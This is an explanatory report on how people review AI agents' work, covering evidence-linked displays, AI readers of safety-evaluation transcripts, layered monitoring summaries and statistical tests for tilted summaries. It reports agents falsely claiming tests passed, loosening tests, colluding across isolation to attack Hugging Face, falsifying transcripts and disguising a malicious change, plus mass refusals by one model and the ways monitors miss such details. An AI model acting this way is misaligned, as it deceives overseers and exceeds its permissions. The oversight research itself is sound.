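Sun and colleagues tested the arrangement on 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection also used in several of the studies of self-reports. They cut most of the sessions off just before the developer objected to something the agent had done. Eight models had to identify the disputed decision and cite the evidence for it.

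All eight models cited at least one of the right units more often with the arranged record than with the original. The gains ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points, and the best models reached 61%. Longer sessions were harder. In the longest third, three of the models averaged 42% with the original record and about 11 points more with the arranged one.

Finding the right passage did not always lead to a better explanation of the problem. One model cited the right evidence more often with the arranged record but described the decision slightly less accurately. A person who follows a link could also reach the right evidence and misread it, as the misread test results in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest.

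The experiment tested models as readers, so it doesn't establish how much the arrangement would help people. Sun and colleagues give five worked examples in which they added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the software had reused a stored response. With the method, Codex found no live request in the record and told the user that the connection was still unverified. Without it, Codex did not disclose the key problem in any of the five cases. These selected examples illustrate what such a display makes possible, but they don't measure how often it would help.

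Atlas, which Suh and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, is meant for scientists who leave an agent to search the literature and run experiments for an hour or more. It displays the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it put off and which it ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did and how that was meant to serve the goal, with links to the papers, experiments or findings involved. The links work in both directions, so a reader can also trace a finding back to the decision behind it.

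The 14 researchers each proposed two questions, and the agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. A typical run produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Each researcher then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and about as long on the other in a standard workspace with a chat window and a file viewer.

Participants rated Atlas higher than the standard workspace for understanding what the agent had decided and why (a median of 6.0 against 3.8) and for making sense of its output (6.0 against 4.0). Their median workload score was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale. The standard workspace contained the same information, but participants had to search the chat for the directions that the agent had rejected or put off. So most of the improvement came from how the information was arranged.

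These measures are all participants' own ratings. The largest effect was on their confidence in choosing what to do next, and the Magentic-UI study gives good reason not to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show whether Atlas helps people verify a run more accurately. Testing that would require runs with known errors, ideally including some that the agent's summary omits.

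Six of the participants kept using Atlas for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. However, most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the different views of the output on their own, and the tree is of little use for catching such errors if people read only the summary.

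### What links can and cannot fix

Links are most useful against claims that have no support. If an agent reports that all tests pass but never ran them, it has no test result to link to, and the reviewer can see that the link is missing. A link from the cart total to a screenshot of the cart would have shown the participant two items instead of three.

This works only if the link leads to something the agent did not write, such as a screenshot or the output of a command. If it leads only to the agent's own account, a false statement looks confirmed, as with the green ticks. The reviewer also has to open the link and judge whether it supports the claim, because it may lead to a real step that doesn't, such as a test of an earlier version of the code. In the second Magentic-UI study, some participants gave the mere presence of evidence as a reason for accepting a wrong answer, and some did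 not look at every screenshot.

Links in a summary cannot lead to steps that the summary leaves out, such as the failed overtime test in the payroll example. Wang and colleagues describe a real run where this could happen. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. A reviewer might read in a summary that the agent had asked for the location and received no answer. Links from that sentence would lead to the message and the waiting, and an attentive reviewer might notice the wrong recipient. But no link would lead to the step where the agent renamed its account, a change it never reversed.

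A display built from the record of the run, such as the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph or Atlas, can show steps that the agent's closing message omits. The difficulty is length, which made the original Magentic-UI trace tiring to read. Since coding agents' reports leave out most actions, a full list of unmentioned steps would be nearly as long as the log.

A shorter list could include only the types of unmentioned steps that often matter, such as deleted files, edited tests, failed commands and changes to accounts. Software could identify many of these without a language model. None of these studies tested such a list with people, and the list would miss any harmful step that looked routine.

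Some errors are omissions, so there is no step to show. One agent never ticked the box for Washington residents, and the laboratory agent never calculated an average for each fly. To notice an omission, a reviewer needs to know in advance what the record should contain. The Specification display provides this by listing the requirements, and one participant liked it best because it showed what the agent had apparently been unable to find.

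The laboratory's lead researcher uses a similar check when an agent analyses how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plots their movements and looks for that pattern before trusting any later results. The check is quick because he knows what to expect. But the plot can still look right if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when data passes between two programming languages.

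## Safety evaluations: AI help in reading transcripts of AI systems

Developers and government institutes test AI models to find out what they can do and whether they misbehave. These tests can produce thousands of transcripts, far more than the testers have time to read. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 of them. Nine models from two developers had each attempted each of 71 hacking puzzles ten times. In these puzzles, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all.

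### What people and software found

Testers usually report the share of tasks that a model solved. UK AISI wanted to know whether anything had distorted that figure, and how the models had gone about the tasks. It divided the reading as follows:

| Reader | What it read | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| People | A sample of failed attempts from ten tasks | Signs of faulty tests and any notable behaviour |
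| Ordinary software | Message counts, message lengths and tool use, plus searches for set phrases | Unusual patterns and outright refusals |
| GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model | Single messages from a subset of the transcripts | Refusing, giving up, and odd or emotional language |

The most serious fault concerned a model that UK AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals were scored as failures to solve the puzzles, although B4 had not tried to solve them.

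Other models stopped working more gradually. They declared a task impossible, asked for help, or gave the user instructions instead of carrying them out. One wrote a long resignation message that began "My dearest friend". Two models barely used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to high. There were also more ordinary failures, such as a model that kept switching between approaches and another that repeated itself.

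People noticed most of these problems first, then used software to measure how common they were. GPT-4.1 had a small role, and UK AISI checked its work only lightly, comparing some of its positive and negative results with the messages but not measuring its accuracy. GPT-4.1 received only what the agents wrote, without their tool calls, so it could not have detected an agent falsely claiming to have run a test. UK AISI had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but found that single messages gave more reliable results.

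### Choosing what to read

Reading failed attempts is a good way to find refusals, but it won't reveal a model that succeeded by cheating. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends also looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Researchers from UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and several other organisations wrote the guide, which suggests sampling transcripts of different lengths and scores, and including a larger share of any rare but important kind. If mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, for example, they should make up more than 5% of the sample.

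Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. The quicker method is likely to miss mistakes like those that Wang and colleagues traced, which typically come well after the start of a run and long before its end.

Keyword searches miss cases too. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but models also refused in words that were not on the list. A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it, so it is worth using one, provided people check how often it is right.

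### Summaries of summaries

Some harms only show up across many interactions. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic faced this problem when it launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how the company summarised Claude's computer use in layers.

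First, a model summarises each interaction, meaning a user's input and Claude's output. This can shrink hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to representative interactions. The model assigns one of several levels of harm described in its instructions, which helps staff decide which reports to read. It can also flag harms that the instructions don't mention. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

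Anthropic's staff checked the first layer of summaries against the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor faults. The model was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the text of the post does not include the number of summaries the staff read. Even so, this is better evidence than a faithfulness score because people also looked for omissions.

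The second layer is harder to validate. Staff read the report on a user first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice. They also measured how well the harm levels matched the staff's judgements, but do not give the results.

This procedure is good at catching false accusations but much weaker at catching omissions, because a report that left out the harmful interactions would give staff no reason to open them. If staff judged such a user harmless from the report alone, the model's harm level would match theirs and count as correct.

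### How much survives three layers

Suppose that software summarises each part of an agent's run, then each run, and finally a whole collection of runs. If each layer keeps a relevant detail with probability 0.9, the chance that the detail reaches the person reading the top layer is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

More than a quarter of such details would be lost, although each layer looks fairly good by itself. With five layers, only 59% would survive.

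The calculation assumes that the layers drop details independently, so that any detail that survives one layer has the same 90% chance of surviving the next. But the layers may tend to drop the same details, particularly if the same model writes them all, in which case up to 90% of details could survive all three. If each layer dropped different details, the figure could fall to 70%.

A higher average can hide heavy losses among details that look routine. For example, 80% of the relevant details might be conspicuous, with each layer keeping 98% of them, while the other 20% look routine and each layer keeps only 58%. A single layer then keeps 90% of the details on average. After three layers, 79% of all the details survive, compared with 73% if each layer kept 90% of both kinds, but only about 20% of the routine-looking ones do. Those details may well include a changed test or an unusual file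 deletion.

Repetition makes a sign of misuse more likely to get through layered summaries. If a click farm leaves the same sign in three separate interactions, and each independently has a 73% chance of reaching the top-level summary, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Layered summaries are therefore much better suited to finding a pattern of misuse than a single serious act.

Flagging helps with single acts. If the first layer flags a detail with probability 0.9 and ordinary software copies every flagged passage unchanged to the top, the detail's chance of reaching the top is 0.9 instead of 0.73. The remaining risk is that the first layer doesn't recognise the detail as important. False flags also add to what people must read, and if there are too many, someone will want to summarise the flags, which could lose details again.

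### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened.

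They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and were often many millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens each, one person would need around 70 years of full-time work to read them.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was so incomplete that even an accurate summary of it could have given a poor picture of the incident. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, they found that most of the relevant activity was missing, and a larger check by OpenAI put the share covered at roughly 30%. OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the agents' main message board and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. Using these, an AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the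 exact action that had produced them and found a likely source for six more.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. In twelve separate sweeps of the full collection, it looked for behaviour such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Additional agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected parts of the transcripts, and an AI agent had chosen most of those parts.

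A detail in a transcript therefore usually had to get onto a list and into an AI-written report before a person saw it. Even then, a person might not read it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final round's output.

METR spot-checked the AI agents' analysis where it could, but found this difficult because both the messages and the AI reports were hard to follow. It acknowledges that it had to defer substantially to the agents. It caught several mistakes, including a draft chart that missed a large amount of data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some of the agents being studied had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep found falsification in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but missed several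 other cases. The falsified parts that METR saw were small experiments, but they mean that even the full record was not completely reliable.

One error was a clear case of framing. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had described the change in a way that made it sound harmless. The AI agent that wrote up the episode did not say explicitly that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, which the investigators used as a reviewer, suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound *too* serious, since other agents had approved the change. METR found no outright lie in either account and no specific evidence that either agent had understated the deception on purpose.

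METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The investigators worried that its summaries could present the agents' reasoning too charitably or make their teamwork seem more impressive than it was. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not notice the model deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

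Another safety review that summer covered far fewer transcripts. After an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a test, UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts.

### A system card scored by models

Developers usually report their own tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. For the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used AI to create many of the transcripts and to score them. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the method, one model tested Mythos Preview in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios that people had written. A separate model scored Mythos Preview's behaviour on roughly 30 measures.

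The sample therefore consisted of situations that people had thought to test. This is a sensible way to look for rare behaviour, but the scores don't show how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

*Section 4b*, from the same third party, reports that Anthropic also tested whether Claude models scored transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. The difference was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but some other Claude models showed more favouritism.

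That result rules out a large effect from the label, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. A model that doesn't recognise an answer as misleading will give it the same generous score whatever name is on the transcript. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* makes a related criticism of a later Anthropic card, that its evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. The lenient judge in the study of coding agents' reports shows that such a problem can go unnoticed until people label some of the same material.

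Anthropic relied on these scores in July 2026 when it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. Another Anthropic system card from 2026 includes a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. Claude's review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is less likely to catch assumptions that the Claude models share.

### Why use AI readers at all

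The main argument for AI readers is that most transcripts would otherwise go unread. METR thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but that a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without them. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, but paying people to read everything would have cost many times more.

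Smaller reviews cost much less. UK AISI paid about £300 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long, failed attempts for ten kinds of statement. At that price per transcript, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000, though the actual cost would probably have been lower because successful attempts tended to be shorter. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI, the American institute, has used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests. Privacy is another argument for using AI to monitor real users' conversations, since Sumers and colleagues note that having staff read unflagged ones would raise concerns.

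Reviewers can also check transcripts with simple counts and phrase searches, which were enough to expose B4's refusals. It makes sense to run these checks first and use a language model for questions that depend on meaning.

AI reading is also better at supporting claims that something happened than claims that nothing did. If a model reports that an agent stole a password, a person can check the passage, but a report that no agent tried to deceive a human has no passage to check, so its reliability depends on the model's ability to notice deception. METR's investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, but they cautioned that their scans could have missed stronger examples. A team whose software has scanned all of its transcripts may feel able to claim that no deception occurred, even though it would know it couldn't claim this after reading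 only 1% of them.

### Testing whether summaries keep what matters

Measuring omissions in a summary starts with a list of the facts that bear on the decision. People should draw up the list from full transcripts before they see the summaries, then count how many of the facts reach the top layer. Checking each layer separately helps find the cause of a loss, but only the final count captures the total loss. The sample must include transcripts that the AI marked as harmless, since any serious omission would probably be among them. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI helped to build, supports part of this process. UK AISI's documentation describes validation as measuring a scanner's accuracy against transcripts that people have labelled.

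Rare events need a different test, because a random sample may not contain any. Testers could add known incidents to copies of real transcripts and count how many appear in the final report. The incidents could include obvious and routine-looking ones, some repeated and some occurring only once. If all of 100 such incidents appeared, the true omission rate for incidents of that kind could still be as high as 3%. The result also wouldn't cover kinds of incident the testers hadn't thought of.

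Neither test would necessarily have caught the mild account of the malicious change, because the summary did mention the incident. Evaluators could detect softening by having one group of people rate how serious an incident is from the transcript and another group rate it from the summary. If the second group's ratings were consistently lower, the summaries would be making the incidents look less serious than they were.

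METR could validate its estimates of when events happened much more easily than the summaries, because it already knew some of the times. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the date on its computer. They then hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds. They had no known answers to check the summaries against, and producing them would have required people to read at least some of the transcripts in full.

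## Finding a small tilt across many summaries

METR's investigators noticed GPT-5.6 Sol adopting the perspective of the agents it read about. If summarisers do this regularly, their summaries will be least reliable about the faults that reviewers most need to catch. This tilt might show only across hundreds or thousands of summaries.

### How a review can inherit the summariser's tilt

The concern rests on five claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

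1. People correct an AI system's faults by reviewing what it did. This is mostly true, although automatic tests and users' complaints also expose faults.
2. Reviewers see much of that behaviour through AI-written text. This is true of developers who rely on coding agents' self-reports, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, and it was true of METR's investigation.
3. The text affects reviewers' judgement. Experiments with shoppers and online volunteers support this, but nobody knows how strongly it applies to professional reviewers.
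4. The summariser shares some faults with the system under review. Language models do make many of the same mistakes, but researchers have measured this on exam questions and similar tasks, not on summaries.
5. The summariser softens or leaves out the faults it shares more often than other faults. For summaries, this is a conjecture. METR's observation and the lenient AI judge of coding agents' claims fit it, but neither compared shared faults with unshared ones.

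Suppose an agent tends to loosen a test when its code can't pass, and a summariser with similar training treats this as routine maintenance. The summariser writes that the agent "updated the tests", and the reviewer approves the work. The same summariser might report a deleted file prominently, so the developers would correct the deletions but not the loosened tests.

Over time, the shared faults would make up more and more of what remained. Suppose an agent starts with 100 faults, half of them shared with the summariser. If the summaries reveal 90% of the unshared faults and 40% of the shared ones, and the developers fix everything they see, 5 unshared and 30 shared faults remain after one round. After a second round at the same rates, fewer than 20 faults are left, and nearly all of them are shared faults, which the summaries tend to hide, so the drop looks like more of a success than it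 is. If the developers also trained the next version on the reviewers' approvals, they would be rewarding those faults.

### How many summaries a test needs

A tilt that raises approvals from 50% to 52% adds a net 2,000 approvals per 100,000 decisions. A single approval is almost no evidence of the tilt. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable an observation is with and without the tilt, is 0.52/0.50, or 1.04. Someone who put the chance of a tilt at 50% before seeing the approval should put it at about 51% afterwards.

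The number of comparisons needed to detect the tilt is approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times V}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in approval rates, 0.02, and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two decisions in each comparison. The constant 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no tilt and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one, both common standards.

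The simplest design compares two separate groups of cases, such as one with AI summaries and one without. $V$ is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.4996, and each group needs about 9,800 cases. Most of the variance arises because some cases deserve approval and others don't.

A paired test, like the one on care records, removes those differences by using two versions of the same source. If the decision flips one way in 3% of pairs and the other way in 1%, the approval rate still changes by two points, but $V$ falls to 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02², or 0.0396. About 780 pairs are then enough, which is 1,560 summaries instead of 19,600.

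The smaller sample size depends on decisions rarely flipping for unrelated reasons. If people make the decisions, a different person must judge each version, because anyone who saw both would recognise the case. Ordinary disagreements between people then add flips in both directions. If 11% of decisions flip one way and 9% the other, the tilt is still two points, but the test needs about 3,900 pairs to detect it.

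### Separating a tilt from noise

Models also add noise, because the same model can give different answers to the same text. The emergency triage audit *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) illustrates the problem. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of short patient descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital. The descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions.

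The direction ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent than the man, divided by the number in which the man was rated less urgent. The last column shows how often the ratings still differed after the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Ratings that differed | Direction ratio | Ratings that differed without name, age and gender |
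|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

With those details gone, the two versions appear to be identical. If so, the last column measures noise, and noise alone could explain nearly all of DeepSeek's 12.0%. But noise should favour neither gender. Without the details, DeepSeek's direction ratio was 1.00, as noise would produce. With them, it rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as it did the man. The tilt is therefore probably real, even though it barely shows in the share of changed ratings.

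Young and Matthews interpreted all five rates as sensitivity to gender because each exceeded a 5% allowance for chance. They measured noise directly only for Gemini, by submitting 500 descriptions twice. The answers differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs. The allowance therefore seems safe for Gemini but not for DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron. The last column isn't a perfect measure of noise either, since a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know a patient's age.

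Noise also determines how many pairs a test needs. Gemini's ratings went against women by a net 1.7 percentage points, and Nemotron's went against men by a net 1.8. Although these tilts are about the same size, the formula above implies that detecting Gemini's would take about 3,200 pairs and detecting Nemotron's about 10,300.

Cruder checks would have missed DeepSeek's tilt. The shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent categories differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the researchers' preset limit of 5. Women and men it rated equally urgent had also been admitted to hospital at almost the same rate. But in pairs of patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man less urgent 10 times.

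These models rated patients instead of writing summaries, but a paired test of summaries faces the same noise. Generating several summaries of each source, as Subbiah and colleagues did with life stories, averages out some of it. Testers must still base significance on the number of sources, not summaries. Otherwise, they can get significant results too often, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) show in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The researchers had ten AI judges vote on which of two answers was better, then drew many samples of 100 such comparisons. For one type of question, 79% of the samples gave a significant result when every vote counted as a separate observation, but only 52% did when each comparison counted once.

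### Why more reviewers do not help

An organisation might hope to remove the tilt by having several people review each case. If they all read the same summary, or summaries by the same model, the average squared error of their combined judgement is

$$\text{average squared error} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reviewers, $b$ is the tilt that the summary gives all of them, and $s$ is the typical size of their individual errors. Suppose that reviewers score cases out of 100, with a shared tilt of 2 points and individual errors of about 10:

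| Reviewers | Average squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 100 = 104 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.2 |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the typical error below 2 points. The first few help a lot because they reduce the effect of individual mistakes. After that, extra reviewers mainly make the group more certain of a score that is still 2 points off. To reduce the tilt itself, someone has to read the source or a summary with a different tilt.

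### Reading random sources in full

A paired test can find only the tilts that someone thought to test for. In the triage audit, Gemini rated women of 65 and over less urgent than men about twice as often as the reverse (a ratio of 2.13), but at ages 18 to 44 the ratio was 0.91, slightly in women's favour. Research on heart attack patients in American hospitals found that women's excess risk of death was greatest at younger ages, so an auditor guided by it would have tested the wrong age group.

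Testing many attributes also takes more pairs per attribute. If 20 tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, they will produce one false alarm on average even if the model has no tilt. Reducing the risk to 0.25% per test corrects for this but raises the number of pairs needed for each attribute from about 780 to about 1,480.

Reading sources in full doesn't require such a guess. If 2% of summaries leave out something important, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of including none is $0.98^{149}$, or about 5%. Asylum caseworkers in the Home Office pilot needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary. At that speed, reading 149 transcripts would take one person about a month.

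This assumes that the reader recognises every important omission. If readers caught only a third, which is about the best physicians did with AI-drafted messages, they would need about 450 readings for the same chance of finding one. They would probably do better if they wrote down the important facts before opening the summary.

A single omission doesn't show a tilt, because summaries could omit facts that count against approval as often as facts that favour it. Suppose that 60% of important omissions make approval more likely and 40% make it less likely. Distinguishing this from an even split, by the same standards as before, takes about 194 omissions. If 2% of summaries contain an important omission, finding that many means checking about 9,700 summaries, which would take one person between six and seven years at the asylum caseworkers' speed.

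Reading summaries at random is therefore better for discovering what they leave out than for measuring which way they lean. Once readers have found a worrying type of omission, testers can build a paired test for it. For example, if a summary has dropped a claimant's explanation for a changed date, testers could create pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the explanation is convincing or weak. They could then count how often the summaries keep the explanation in each version.

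### How far different models' errors coincide

A second summariser from another developer is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as language models often do on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

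Some of that agreement may reflect mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it compared got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. These cases are too few to explain the overall pattern.

An AI judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%.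 On multiple-choice versions with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

This is the closest evidence for the conjecture that a summariser tends to hide the faults it shares. It is only an analogy, because a summariser selects facts from a text it is given and doesn't need to know the answer to an exam question. Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so the problem could grow.

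Researchers can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6.

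When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. The shared errors also leaned toward seeing contradictions that weren't there. This accounted for 51% of the mistakes on sentence pairs that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and the answer most people gave may not always be the only reasonable one. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

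Kohli estimated that ten people's votes would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That may be too high, because the estimate treats people as interchangeable and so misses groups who make the same mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues found even more overlap in errors among recent leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, identified the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. The correlation between the leading models' errors and those of small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

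An invented calculation shows what these correlations could mean for summaries. Suppose that the first summariser misses 10% of important facts. If the second misses a share $p_2$ and the first a share $p_1$, the chance that both miss the same fact is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

| Second summariser | Facts it misses | Correlation | Facts both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
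| Another leading model | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Small open model | 40% | 0.07 | 5.0% |

A second leading model would therefore recover 4 of the 10 percentage points of missed facts, instead of the 9 it would recover if the models' omissions were independent. The small model would do about as well despite missing far more, because it misses different things. These correlations come from comparing answers and may be higher or lower for omissions. Two summaries also take longer to read, though a reviewer could use disagreements between them to decide which sources to open. Those sources would not be a random sample, so the reviewer couldn't use them to estimate how common omissions are overall.

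### Critics and fixed questions

A second model could instead look only for what the first left out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early test of AI critics, Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in deliberately misleading summaries. But the models sometimes seemed to have relevant knowledge that their criticisms didn't include.

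Later work on omissions is less encouraging. Fu and colleagues found that models were worse at identifying deleted lines when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a critic may struggle to spot one missing caveat in an otherwise thorough summary.

A critic of a summary also has to decide which gaps matter, because a summary leaves out nearly everything in the source. If the critic, like the summariser, treats loosened tests as routine, it won't list their omission. Fox and colleagues cite a similar finding from outside medicine that an AI reviewer can query only the missing items it can name.

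Listing the items to check in advance avoids part of this difficulty. In one of Fox and colleagues' cases, a critical finding from a physical examination came up twice in the consultation. An AI judge that assessed the note as a whole passed the original and two versions from which the researchers had removed the finding in different ways. A fact-by-fact check identified the missing finding in the version that omitted it entirely, and a physician who did not know how the note had been altered agreed. This is only one favourable case, and the better of the fact-by-fact methods still missed most omissions. A model had drawn up the list of facts for that method, so anything it left out went unchecked.

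People can write the questions instead and require every summary to answer them. For a coding agent, the questions might include "Did the agent change, delete or skip any test?" and "Which commands failed?" For an asylum interview, they might include "Did the claimant correct or explain an earlier answer?" A summary that omits one of these facts then has either a missing answer, which is easy to see, or a false one, such as a wrong "no", which a faithfulness check can catch by comparing it with the source.

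The evidence for such questions is indirect but promising. GPT-6 Astra caught far more of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports when it was told what to check. Fixed questions don't cover anything left off the list, and the summariser can still soften its answers. Reading randomly chosen cases in full could help keep the list up to date, and links to the evidence would make the answers quicker to verify.

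Telling the model to be fair is less reliable. Young and Matthews instructed the triage models to ignore patients' demographics. Gemini's direction ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's fell only from 2.15 to 2.12. The share of ratings that differed within pairs rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. An organisation that changes its instructions to correct a tilt therefore needs to repeat the test.

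### Human tilts and close decisions

People's summaries are tilted too, and replacing a model with a person would not help if the person's tilt were larger. As with care records, a single model applies its tilt to every case, while different people's tilts partly cancel out across a caseload. But common training, targets or office habits can give caseworkers a shared tilt, and nobody appears to have measured whether it is larger or smaller than a model's.

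Another objection, which is largely right, is that a small tilt matters only when a decision is close. If the strength of cases follows a bell curve, a tilt of 0.05 standard deviations toward approval raises an approval rate of 50% to 52%, which changes about 2,000 decisions in 100,000. The same tilt changes about 500 if reviewers already approve 95% of cases, and only about 130 if they approve 99%.

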